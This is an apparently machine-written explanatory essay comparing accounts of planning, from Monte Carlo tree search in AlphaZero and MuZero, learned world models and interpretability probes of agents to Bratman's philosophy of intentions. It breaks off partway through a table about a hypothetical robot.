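# Planning in reinforcement learning agents and in sequence models, and what counts as a plan

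## Background: two ways of training a network, and how researchers look inside

In artificial intelligence, planning means using predictions about the future to decide what to do now. A clear example is a chess program that tries out moves on an internal copy of the board and plays the one that leads to the best predicted position. For decades, engineers built this ability by hand, giving a program a model of its surroundings and a procedure for using it. They now also train neural networks without these hand-built parts, some on games and some on text. Researchers have found information about future moves or words inside several of these networks, but they disagree about what the networks are doing and what should count as planning.

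Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, define decision-time planning as choosing the present action by predicting and evaluating what future actions would lead to. They shorten this to "planning", and the word has the same meaning here unless qualified. "Plan" is a looser term. It means at least a representation of future actions or outputs that helps determine what a system does before it reaches them, but what else a plan requires is disputed.

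The question matters in practice because people who supervise language models mostly read what the models write, including the step-by-step reasoning that many models now produce before an answer. If a plan exists only in a network's internal numbers, they cannot find it by reading the output.

### Learning from reward

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations that use adjustable numbers called weights. An input passes through layers, each producing intermediate numbers called activations, which feed into the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs score well on some measure. The measures relevant here are reward and accuracy at predicting text.

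In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step the agent receives a state (the arrangement of pieces on a board, say), takes an action, and gets back a reward, which is a single number, together with the next state. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. Training does not aim at the largest next reward. It aims at the largest return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

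G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward for the next action, R₂ is the reward for the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows a given policy. The value of an action is the expected return if the agent takes that action first and then follows the policy. An agent with accurate action values can act well over the long run just by taking the action with the highest value.

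The agent can get these numbers in two ways. Model-based algorithms compute the value of each candidate action from scratch, whereas model-free algorithms use values they computed and stored earlier, which takes less computation at the time of choice but is less flexible (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017, *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*). A model-based agent needs an environment model, which is anything that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and an action. A model-free agent learns directly from the rewards that followed its past actions.

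"Model-free" describes how engineers built and trained an agent. Such an agent has no separate, explicit model of its environment, but the term doesn't specify what its network may have learned to compute during training.

### The two doors

Suppose an agent stands in a room with two doors. The left door gives a reward of 1 immediately. The right door gives no reward at first but leads into a corridor, where the agent receives a reward of 10 two steps later. With a discount rate of 0.9, the left door is worth 1 and the right door is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so a good agent goes right.

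A model-based agent simulates going through each door, follows the corridor to its end in the simulation, and compares 1 with 8.1. A model-free agent that has walked the corridor many times looks up the stored numbers 1 and 8.1. Both agents pick the same door, so an observer who sees only the choice cannot tell whether the agent planned.

Suppose we now swap the rewards, so that the left door immediately gives a reward of 10 and the corridor ends in a reward of 1. Both agents receive this information, but neither can retrain.

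| | Left door | Right door | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap, either agent | 1 | 8.1 | right |
| After the swap, simulating agent | 10 | 0.81 | left |
| After the swap, stored-value agent | 1 | 8.1 | right |

The simulating agent changes the reward in its model, runs the simulation again and goes left on its next try. The other agent has no model in which to record the change. Its stored value of 8.1 combines the size of the reward with the distance to it, but doesn't record where the reward was.

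The stored-value agent has to walk the route again to correct its values. In a common learning rule, each step moves the stored value of an action toward the reward just received plus 0.9 times the best stored value in the next state. In the simplest version, each step replaces the old value with that sum. Before the swap, the agent stores 8.1 for the right door, 9 for the first stretch of corridor and 10 for the last. The first walk after the swap changes only the last value, from 10 to 1. The second lowers the middle value to 0.9. The third lowers the value of the right door to 0.81, which is less than the 1 still stored for the left door, so on the fourth visit the agent goes left and finds the reward of 10.

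Psychologists ran a test of this sort on rats in the early 1980s. The rats first learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then took the lever away and taught the rats to dislike the pellets by pairing them with a drug that causes nausea. When the lever came back, these rats pressed it less than untreated rats from the start, although no press had ever led to sickness. In a follow-up experiment, rats that had made 100 rewarded presses reacted the same way, but rats that had made 500 kept pressing. Long practice seems to have turned pressing from a choice guided by its outcome into a habit.

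An agent can pass the moved-reward test without simulating any steps, though. It can store, for each action, how often it expects to reach each later state, with distant visits discounted, and keep the rewards in a separate list. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, describe this scheme, the successor representation, as a summary of the long-range predictive relationships between states. In the two-door room, the agent would store 0.81 for reaching the end of the corridor through the right door. When the reward there changes to 1, the agent multiplies the two numbers, compares the result with 10 for the left door, and switches at once. This scheme fails only when the layout changes. If someone bricks up the corridor, the stored 0.81 is out of date, while an agent that simulates with an updated model finds the wall.

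Experiments on people have met the same difficulty. In a common task, participants make two choices in a row, and the first usually leads to one outcome but sometimes to a rarer one. Unlike a simple model-free learner, a model-based learner should take into account which outcome occurred before crediting the first choice with a reward. Early results suggested that people mix the two strategies. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that some researchers have since argued that a more sophisticated model-free learner could produce behavior that looks model-based, while others have argued that real planning under wrong assumptions about the task could look model-free.

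### Planning during training

An agent can also use a model before it has to choose an action. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, presented Dyna, a family of designs that alternate between acting in the world and practising on a learned model of it. In one version, the agent records the state and reward that follow each real step. It then picks some states and actions it has already tried, takes their recorded outcomes from the model, and updates its stored values as if those steps had just happened again. In a standard demonstration on a maze with 47 positions, an agent with no simulated steps needed about 25 attempts to find a near-optimal route. With five simulated steps for each real step, it needed about five, and with fifty, about three.

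When this agent acts, however, it looks up a number. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this use of a model background planning and contrasts it with decision-time planning. Its example of the latter is MuZero, a game-playing program that uses a learned model to search a tree of possible moves. The difference affects how to interpret the two-door test. If a Dyna agent learns of the swap and has time before its next visit, simulated steps can update its stored numbers all the way back to the first door, and the agent will go left without having taken a real step down the corridor. "No retraining" must therefore rule out simulated practice too.

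The test is even harder to apply to the networks in dispute. A network that plays a puzzle usually receives the whole board as input, including the goals, so moving a goal gives it a different state. A policy trained on many boards may respond well to that new state without any simulation. This is a large part of why researchers look inside the network.

### Learning from text

A language model is a sequence model: a network that learns to predict the elements of a sequence, in this case tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every position in a training text the model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and training lowers the sum

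−log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) − …

where each x is the token that really stands in the text. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 for the right token costs about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. No term in the sum asks for a good paragraph or a finished rhyme. Each concerns one token, given the tokens before it.

During training, a language model predicts each token from the preceding tokens of the training text, even if its own predictions were different. This is called teacher forcing. Suppose the text is "The cat sat on the mat", and after "The cat" the model gives "slept" the highest probability. Training adjusts the model to make "sat" more probable, and the next prediction is still based on "The cat sat". A deployed model instead continues from what it has just written. Researchers disagree about whether teacher forcing does too little to make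 models learn to plan.

Most current language models are transformers, networks that keep a separate list of numbers, called a vector, for each position in the text. Each layer adds something to each vector, and researchers call the running total at a position the residual stream. Positions exchange information through an operation called attention. At each position, the network computes weights for that position and the earlier ones, with higher weights where the content is more relevant. It then adds the weighted mixture of their information to the position's vector. These language models block attention to later positions because they could otherwise copy the text they are supposed to predict.

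Information thus travels only from earlier positions to later ones. If a network computes something at the fifth word that is relevant to the twelfth, attention can carry it there, directly or through the positions in between. The network could also compute it again at the twelfth word, and the written text would look the same. Training works backwards along these connections. When a later prediction uses activations from an earlier position, an error in that prediction also adjusts the weights that produced those activations. Training can therefore favour early computation that only helps several words later, even though each term in the sum concerns a single token.

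Reinforcement learning also applies to text. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model's probabilities for that token are its policy. Developers often train a language model first to predict the next token and then to maximize reward. Bush and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1, a language model whose reasoning abilities come mainly from reinforcement learning and which revises its reasoning as it writes.

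### Looking inside

To find out what a network represents, researchers often start with a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's activations. They run the network on many inputs, record the activations at one place, and label each recording with the fact of interest. Then they train the probe to predict the label from the activations. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes probes as simple linear or logistic regression models that learn the direction in activation space corresponding to a concept. Given a vector of activations g, a linear probe computes a score wₖ · g for each possible label k, where wₖ is a vector learned for that label, and picks the label with the highest score.

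Bush and colleagues used such probes on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction in which a box would next leave that square, if any ever did. It read 32 activations and chose among five answers, so it had only 160 adjustable numbers, too few to work out the puzzle by itself. As a check, the researchers trained matching probes on the raw board, and these did far worse. A probe that clearly beats such a baseline is good evidence that the network has computed the information, but not that the network uses it. A failed probe does not prove that the information is absent, because the network may hold it in a form that a simple classifier cannot read.

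To learn what the activations do, researchers have to change them. The crudest method is ablation, in which they set some activations to zero, or to their average, and check what the network can no longer do. If performance collapses, the network probably depended on those activations, although the ablation may also have put it in a state that never occurs in normal operation. If performance doesn't change, the activations may still matter, because another part of the network may have compensated.

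Patching is more selective. In the two-door room, a researcher would run an agent once with the large reward on the left and once with it on the right, copy one group of activations from the first run into the second, and see whether the choice of door changes. If it does, those activations carry information that differs between the two runs and affects the choice, but the result does not explain how the network arrived at that information. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) ranks patching as the gold standard for tracing causes, but notes that it requires a lot of computation because the number of possible patches grows explosively. The results also vary with the pair of inputs, the size of the patch and the measure of behaviour, a caution that *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats from earlier work on method. A patching result is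 more trustworthy if it holds when those choices change.

In steering, researchers add a direction to the activations while the network runs. Bush and colleagues added the vectors wₖ from their probes at chosen squares to push the agent toward a longer route than it would normally take. They also tried random vectors of similar size as a control. In the levels where the agent itself had to take a detour, the probe vectors succeeded more than 90 percent of the time at every layer and the random ones about 30 percent, so a success rate can be misleading without a control. Successful steering shows that a direction can control behaviour, but not that the network relies on that direction when nobody interferes. A vector that works on one set of inputs may also fail on another.

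The methods above require the researcher to have some idea what to look for or where. Sparse autoencoders relax that requirement. They are auxiliary networks that learn, without labels, to approximate activations as combinations of a few features from a very large dictionary. People then inspect the inputs that activate a feature and give it a name, such as "words that rhyme with *rabbit*". The method can find representations that nobody thought to probe for, but because the approximation is imperfect, the dictionary may lack a feature that the network contains. The name is also a human guess about what the feature does, so researchers often patch the features they find to see which ones affect the output.

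## The view that planning is search through a model of the environment

On the strictest view, an agent plans only if it runs a model of its environment forward and compares the results, as the simulating agent in the two-door room did. The main attraction of this view is that engineers can point to every part of the process without training a probe to find it. In a chess program, the model is the code that applies the rules, the candidate actions are the legal moves, the predicted outcomes are the positions those moves lead to, and the evaluation is a score for each position.

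Engineers can also check that the parts work as intended. When the simulating agent switched doors after the rewards were swapped, only its model had changed, so the model's new predictions must have caused the switch.

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a short paper for a 2026 conference on philosophy and psychology, defines planning as "simulation of outcomes from future decisions using a model of the environment." The paper uses this definition to criticise the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of plans as intentions, but the definition doesn't depend on that criticism. Its evidence comes from experiments with two successive choices, like those Kuperwajs and colleagues discuss. If people simulate, their first choice should depend on how well it has turned out before, how likely it is to lead to each later option, and what those options are now worth. Experiments often find all three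 influences.

This is good evidence against the simplest stored-value learner but weaker evidence for simulation, because the successor representation or a more sophisticated model-free learner might produce similar choices. The thesis therefore depends on an inference from behaviour when it is applied to people, but not when it is applied to a program whose search we can read line by line.

### Tree search, one simulation at a time

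In most games, a program cannot try every sequence of moves. With 30 moves available in each position, there are 729 million sequences of six moves. Monte Carlo tree search instead builds a partial tree of future positions, rooted at the current one, and mostly explores the branches that look promising.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, which combines this search with a neural network. The network takes a position and produces a prior probability for each move and a value that estimates how the game will turn out. For each move a in a position s, the search stores the prior P(s,a), the number of times it has tried the move, N(s,a), and the average value it has found by doing so, Q(s,a). It updates these numbers over many rounds, called simulations, each of which has four steps.

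The first step is selection. Starting at the root, the search repeatedly follows the action with the highest score. The scoring rule here is a slightly simplified version of one from Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*:

Q(s,a) + c P(s,a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

N(s) is the total number of times the search has tried any action from s, and c sets the weight of the second term. The first term favours actions that have led to good positions. The second favours actions that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks each time the search tries the action again. Suppose c is 1 and the search has gone through a position nine times, eight times with action A and once with action B:

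| Action | Q | P | N | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.8 | 8 | 0.8 × 3 / 9 = 0.27 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 × 3 / 2 = 0.30 | 0.70 |

The search explores B, although the network gave it only a quarter of A's prior probability.

Selection continues below B until the search comes to an action it has never tried. It then uses the model to find out what position that action leads to and adds the position to the tree, which is the expansion step. Next comes evaluation, in which the network supplies a value for the new position and priors for the moves available there. (Older versions of the method played random moves to the end of the game at this point, hence "Monte Carlo".)

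The last step is backup, which carries the new value up the path to the root and updates the average and count of every action along it. Suppose the new position is worth 0.1 to the player choosing between A and B, and there are no rewards along the way. B's average falls from 0.4 to 0.25 and its count rises to 2. The scores are now 0.58 for A and 0.46 for B, so the next simulation to reach the choice between A and B follows A. If the new position had been worth 0.9, B's average would have risen to 0.65 and its score to 0.86, and the next simulation would have followed B again.

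After its last simulation, AlphaZero plays the root action with the most visits, at least in competition. If the search had stopped at the point shown in the table above, it would have played A. B had the better average, but from only one visit.

In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move. In matches it examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, then a leading conventional chess program, and it lost none of 100 games. Silver and colleagues attribute its success with fewer positions to the network, which directs the search to the most promising lines. AlphaZero also played better when it had more time per move. The network stays the same during a game, so the extra strength must have come from the extra search, which is very direct evidence of decision-time planning.

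### What changes when the program learns its model

AlphaZero's search needed the rules of each game to work out the next position, exclude illegal moves, and recognise the end of a game. A robot usually has no such rules for its environment. Schrittwieser and colleagues therefore built MuZero, which learns a model and searches through that.

MuZero's model has three parts. The first turns recent observations, such as images of a board or a video-game screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and predicts a value and a probability for each action. The search runs as before, except that each position in the tree is a hidden state. MuZero excludes illegal moves only at the root, where the real environment is available. Deeper in the tree, it relies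 on what it has learned. It can also search past the end of a game, where the network should keep predicting the same result.

To train its model, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes the starting point as a hidden state, and computes a new hidden state for each of the next five actions. At each step, it compares its predicted reward with the real one, its predicted value with the later outcome, and its action probabilities with how often the search visited each action at that point. This training doesn't require a hidden state to contain enough information to reconstruct the board. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, concludes from this that a model can be useful without predicting what the agent will observe.

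This makes it harder to say what an environment model is. AlphaZero's model produces chess positions that a person could check, whereas MuZero's produces lists of numbers that only need to yield accurate predictions of rewards, values and good actions. MuZero still matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and it outscored the best earlier model-free agent in 42 of 57 Atari video games. In Go, longer searches kept improving its play up to ten seconds, although it had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second.

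In Atari, by contrast, more search helped only a little, and the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations per move. MuZero already played well with a single simulation, which amounts to acting on the network's probabilities alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the network had learned the benefits of search during training. The network learns to imitate the results of each search, and the next search starts from the improved network, so after enough rounds search may add little.

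### Search during training and search at the moment of choice

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, measured how much each use of search contributes. They trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Go on a small board, Sokoban, Atari games and simulated bodies that must balance or run. Some versions used deep search only to produce the action probabilities that the network learned to imitate, and others used it only to choose actions while gathering experience. The scores below are medians across the tasks, scaled so that an untrained network gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100.

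| Where the agent used deep search | Score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (the model looked only one step ahead, to produce learning targets) | 46.7 |
| Only to produce learning targets | 68.5 |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| For both of these | 90.3 |
| For both, and to choose actions in the final test | 100 |

Most of the gain came from search during training. In a separate comparison, the trained agents lost a median of 7.4 percentage points when the researchers switched off search in the final test. The loss was large only in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent must swing a jointed pendulum upright. Deep search also mattered less than expected in training, where trees only two steps deep gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go.

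Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the learned model with a perfect simulator. With 625 simulations per move, the score in the Atari game Ms. Pacman more than doubled, so changing the model can greatly change an agent's behaviour. Part of that gain may have come from information in the simulator that was hidden from the player, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible. Across all the tasks, the median gain was only about two points.

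Another result shows that an agent can have all the listed parts and still choose poorly. Hamrick and colleagues replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which considers every action regardless of the network's priors. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to look one step ahead for each action and take the one with the highest predicted value. This agent had candidate actions, correct predicted outcomes (when it used the simulator), an evaluation and a choice, but it did much worse than an agent that simply followed the network's probabilities. The researchers attributed this to poor value estimates for actions that the agent rarely took in training. Tree search avoids most of these errors because the priors steer it away from such actions.

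The network matters just as much in unfamiliar environments. In a simplified Pac-Man game, search slightly helped agents trained on a few mazes when they played new ones, and it helped somewhat more when they searched with the perfect simulator. Even then, they performed well below agents trained directly on the new mazes. The experiments covered agents that each learned one task, mostly in predictable and fully visible environments, so search may matter more for an agent that faces many tasks.

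Someone who holds that planning is search can accept all of this, but has to say that a MuZero agent stops planning when its search is switched off, even on tasks where its behaviour hardly changes. The agent then acts on a policy that earlier planning helped to train. These experiments measured scores, so they do not show whether the policy network had learned to do something like search in its activations.

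### Planners that learn how to improve a plan

In tree search, people write the search procedure and the network only guides it. Recent work trains the procedure as well. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) introduced RP1, a planner for robot-like tasks that works with an already trained world model (an environment model, usually a learned one). RP1 starts with a plan of 25 small movements, all set to zero, and revises it repeatedly. In each round, it runs the plan through the world model to predict the final state. A second network, the critic, estimates how long it would take to reach the goal from that state, and RP1 computes how small changes to each movement would alter the estimate. A third network then uses the plan and these numbers to produce a revised plan.

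The revising network receives information about the scene and the goal only through those numbers. Sommer and Schilling designed it this way so that it would have to learn a general method for improving plans instead of memorising which movements suit which scene.

RP1 ran the world model 9 times for each decision, while the strongest competing method, the cross-entropy method, ran it 9,000 times. The cross-entropy method samples many action sequences at random, keeps the best, samples new ones similar to those, and repeats. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of both methods with the same world model.

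| Task | Cross-entropy method, scoring outcomes by similarity to the goal | Cross-entropy method with RP1's critic | RP1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point in another room, 100 steps away | 13.3 | 73.0 | 99.3 |
| Move a two-part arm to a precise position | 80.3 | 63.3 | 95.3 |
| Put a cube at a goal 25 steps away | 74.0 | 80.0 | 92.7 |

On the cube task, a robot that did nothing would have scored 56 percent, so the gap between the methods is wider than it looks. With a different world model and a nearer goal in the two-room task, RP1 scored 98 percent and the cross-entropy method with the critic scored 100. RP1's advantage was smaller in time than in runs, because a graphics processor can run many sequences at once. RP1 was 13 times faster for one planner and 67 times faster when 50 planners shared the processor.

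Sommer and Schilling also looked at RP1's failures, which show how much its choices depend on the model. In some of them, RP1's plan worked only in the world model, which had predicted that the cube would stick to the robot's arm even though the gripper missed it. After the researchers trained the model further on these failures and retrained the planner on the corrected model, success rose from 92.7 to 95.0 percent with one world model and from 85.3 to 93.3 percent with another. This test is less controlled than moving the reward in the two-door room, because the planner changed along with the model.

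RP1 fits the simulation thesis well, but it counts as search only in a loose sense, because it keeps revising one plan rather than building a tree or holding a set of rival plans. Sommer and Schilling compared RP1 only with other planners, not with a network that had learned from the same critic to act directly, so their results can't show whether planning was necessary for these tasks.

How much search a task needs seems to depend heavily on the model. In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran planners with full and reduced amounts of search from the same starting points and looked for a reduced amount that lowered success rates little or not at all. The amount they settled on ranged from 3.3 to 80 percent of the original, depending on the model and the task. The planner that most often needed only 3.3 percent includes a network that can propose actions by itself,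 which may be why. In a task of pushing a T-shaped block, one planner succeeded in 96 percent of trials whether it scored 2,400 or 9,000 action sequences per decision, although it took different actions in the two cases.

### Does the model have to be accurate, or even separate?

An agent can contain an explicit model that predicts badly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, 2026) tested three well-known systems on simple control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. They gave each world model a recorded series of actions and compared the hidden states it predicted with those it computed from the real observations. Two of the systems, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, earned high rewards when they learned from images, even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps.

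This is less surprising than it sounds for DreamerV3, because it uses its model to train a policy and doesn't use the model when it acts. TD-MPC2 does plan with its model when it acts, but Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that its other networks, which estimate values and propose actions, may make up for the model's poor predictions. The third system, LeWM, has no reward-trained networks to compensate, and its predictions from images were not good enough for it to earn much reward.

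This may be too strict a test of planning, though. The recorded actions were random, so they could lead to states that a trained agent rarely visits. The researchers also count a model as good only if it preserves the whole state of the environment, whereas MuZero's model only has to predict what matters for choosing actions. A model can get many details wrong and still rank the actions correctly. Even so, the experiment shows that we can't conclude that accurate simulation explains an agent's success just because the agent has a component called a world model.

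An agent with no such component may still have learned a model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, however engineers built or trained it. They define a model as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

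The proof makes several assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states, its rules don't change, the agent can observe it completely, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent has at least two actions and always responds in the same way to the same history and goal. Goals can be sequences, such as "reach the kitchen, then the hall", or alternatives between sequences, and n is the largest number of steps in a sequence that the agent can handle. The agent also has a maximum failure rate δ (delta), which measures it against the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80 percent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 has to achieve it at least 72 percent of the time. From the choices of any such agent with n greater than 1, one can compute an estimate of P whose error is at most

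√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The estimate comes from offering the agent choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose someone can bet that a biased coin will come up heads either at most k times in 100 tosses or more than k times. If they know that the probability of heads is 0.7, they will switch from the second bet to the first when k is around 70, so an observer can work out the bias from the bets alone. In the same way, the agent's choice between two goals shows which is more achievable.

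If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 when n is 11 and 0.07 when n is 101. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. When n is 101, the error limit for an event of probability 0.01 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent might know nothing about the event. Richens and colleagues also proved that no procedure can recover even rough probabilities from the choices of an agent that is optimal only at goals about the next step.

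They also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the assumptions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem weakens the case for requiring a separate model, because a sufficiently capable agent has the information that a model contains even if no engineer built one into it. But Richens and colleagues state that their proof shows only that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Suppose a table listed the right action for every history and goal. Someone could work out the environment's probabilities from its entries, but looking up an action would involve no simulation. The recovered model also describes the environment, and the agent may compute something different when it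 chooses an action. The theorem does not apply to an agent trained for one narrow goal.

The simulation thesis is therefore about whether an agent's predictions produce its choices. It shouldn't matter whether those predictions come from a component that an engineer labelled as a model or from computations spread through a single network. In a single network, though, researchers have to find the predictions and change them to see whether the choice changes too.

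## The view that a plan is a settled intention that guides later steps

A program such as MuZero chooses a move, waits for the reply and searches again. Its search may have found a promising line of ten moves, but the program isn't committed to playing the second. A plan in the everyday sense usually lasts longer. Someone who decided on Monday to fly home on Sunday still has that plan on Thursday, even while thinking about something else.

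In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) builds a theory of planning around lasting decisions. He treats an intention to do something later as part of a larger plan, most of which the person may not have worked out yet. He explains what such an intention is by describing its role in the person's later thinking.

Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) gives an example in which he is staying at a hotel and intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening. His plan is partial because he hasn't decided how to get to the airport, but his intention to fly means he needs to decide. He rules out the afternoon limousine without weighing its merits, because he also plans to see an old friend that afternoon. That leaves a taxi or a bus after the meeting, which he compares on speed, convenience and cost. He doesn't reconsider whether to fly home on Sunday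 while he compares them.

A person's plans have to be consistent with one another and with the person's beliefs, which rules out the limousine. The person also has to fill in the missing steps in time to act on them, a demand Bratman calls means-end coherence. Intentions have to resist reconsideration too, because meeting these demands would save little thought if the person kept reopening the original decision.

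Bratman gives two reasons for deciding in advance. Thinking takes time, and people may have little time when they need to act. They also need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. For example, his spouse can arrange to meet him only if he is likely to stick to his plan.

Bratman thinks intentions are more settled than the philosopher Donald Davidson suggested. Davidson had compared an intention to an interim report, a judgment of what seems best given what the person knows now, which new information can simply replace. Suppose you have chosen the theatre over a piano concert, and at the door you find that the tickets cost more than you expected, though you can afford them. It may be reasonable to go in even if a fresh comparison would have favoured the concert, because comparing takes time and effort and you may have arranged other things around the theatre. Usually you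 reconsider or don't out of habit, and Bratman judges the habit by how well it serves you over the long run.

This stability has limits. You have to reconsider if you come to believe that you can't do what you intended. You also have to reconsider if changing course would obviously be worth the trouble, unless you have some reason to distrust your own judgment.

### Plans as programs for action

Psychologists had arrived at a related idea a generation earlier. *Images and Plans*, the opening chapter of *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (Miller, Galanter and Pribram, 1960), describes someone who decides while brushing their teeth to answer a pile of letters after lunch. That decision is enough of a plan for the morning. After lunch, the person works out each action as it comes up, picking up a letter, reading it, drafting a reply and looking for a stamp.

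A plan in their sense is a hierarchical set of instructions that controls the order in which someone performs a series of actions. For example, "answer the letters" is at the top, with "write a reply" below it and "find a stamp" below that. Their book borrowed from cybernetics, the study of control by feedback. *Information Processing*, a review of that influence on psychology, describes the book's central idea as a plan or program that guides behaviour. The basic unit of a plan is a loop of testing and operating. A person hammering a nail checks whether it is flush with the wood, strikes it if it isn't, and checks again.

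Miller and colleagues proposed plans to fill a gap between knowledge and action in earlier theories. Edward Tolman had argued that rats find their way through mazes with a kind of internal map. His critic Edwin Guthrie objected that the theory left the rat "buried in thought", because a map that shows where the food is doesn't make the rat walk there. Miller and colleagues accepted the objection. The proof by Richens and colleagues leaves the same gap between having a model and acting on it.

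But Bratman requires a plan to do more than control the order of steps. *We do as we construe*, a paper on how people carry out extended tasks, compares such structures to a recipe, which guides the cooking only once someone has decided to cook. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, therefore distinguish the recipes an agent knows from the plans it has adopted, and use the word "plan" only for the latter.

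Habits also fit one of the two ideas of a plan but not the other. *Hierarchical Action Control* describes habits as parts of "chunked" sequences. An animal selects the whole sequence as a unit and then runs through it without using feedback from the individual steps. The sequence fixes the order of the actions, but it leaves the animal nothing to work out and no occasion to stop halfway. The sequence lacks even the repeated tests that Miller, Galanter and Pribram built into their basic unit.

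### The objection from reinforcement learning

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, the conference paper that defines planning as simulation, disputes two claims it attributes to Bratman. The first is that forming an intention comes before planning and ends deliberation. The second is that forming an intention switches a person from thinking about ends to thinking about means.

The paper argues that if planning is simulation, both claims get the order wrong. The steps an agent simulates to value an option are the means, so it has already considered the means when it picks the end. The simulation is also the deliberation, so there is no later planning stage for an intention to introduce. At best, the intention forms during planning. The paper extends this to fine detail, such as choosing to have a drink and choosing the arm movement that will pick it up.

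An example shows what is right in this. Suppose a holiday on the coast is worth 10 to someone and one in the mountains is worth 8, but the cheapest journey costs 6 to the coast and 1 to the mountains. After subtracting the fare, the coast is worth 4 and the mountains 7. A person who picks the destination before looking at train fares goes to the coast and does worse.

Bratman can accept all of this, however, because his account allows a person to think about train fares before choosing a destination. His claim is that once the person has decided to go to the mountains, they compare trains there without reconsidering the coast. In the hotel example, too, the intention to fly home settles only whether to fly, and a good deal of deliberation follows it.

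Part of the disagreement is about the word "planning". The paper uses it for the thinking that leads to a decision, while Bratman is mostly interested in how a decision shapes later thinking. The two-choice experiments behind the paper's definition don't settle the rest of the disagreement, because they test how people arrive at a choice. To test whether a settled choice constrains later thought, an experimenter would have to give people time to settle on something and then offer them a reason to change their minds.

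Reinforcement learning also has its own way of representing commitment. The paper mentions "options", which bundle many small actions into one course of action that an agent can select as a whole. An agent that picks an option and follows it until it ends, without comparing it with the others at every step, behaves much as Bratman describes. His view therefore conflicts only with the definition of planning as nothing more than simulation, which someone could reject while keeping the rest of reinforcement learning.

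### Why an agent with limited time would commit

The best reply to the objection predates it and comes from Bratman and colleagues, who start from the fact that the world changes while an agent thinks. An agent with unlimited computing power could work out the best course of action again at every instant, but a real agent that tried this might finish its calculation after the facts it relied on had changed.

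Settling one choice before considering the next reduces the number of options to compare. With 5 destinations, 6 trains to each and 8 hotels in each, there are 240 possible trips. Someone who settles the destination, then the train, then the hotel considers only 5 + 6 + 8 = 19 options, but will sometimes end up on the coast when the mountains would have been better. This is the error described in the reinforcement learning objection. Whether considering fewer options is worth that error depends on how much effort thinking takes, which a definition of planning as simulation leaves out.

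Bratman and colleagues turned the reply into a design for artificial agents, an early example of a belief-desire-intention architecture. The agent stores its beliefs, its desires and the intentions that make up its plans. One component searches for ways to complete unfinished plans, and another detects opportunities and threats in the environment. Both propose options, and a filter blocks those that conflict with existing plans. The agent then weighs only the remaining options against one another, and the one it chooses becomes a new intention.

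The filter has to use much less computation than full deliberation, or there would be no saving. For example, it might only check whether two activities overlap in time. Bratman and colleagues accept that such a filter will wrongly reject some options and wrongly admit others.

A filter that nothing could override would make the agent dangerously rigid, so a second mechanism runs alongside it. This mechanism lists conditions under which the agent considers a blocked option anyway and reconsiders the plan that blocked it. Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders and bold when it keeps to its plan. They illustrate the difference with Rosie, an imaginary robot that sets out to repair a computer display by replacing its picture tube.

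| What Rosie finds on arrival | Does Rosie reconsider? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast off | Yes | Rosie turns it up and saves a tube, so the thinking pays |
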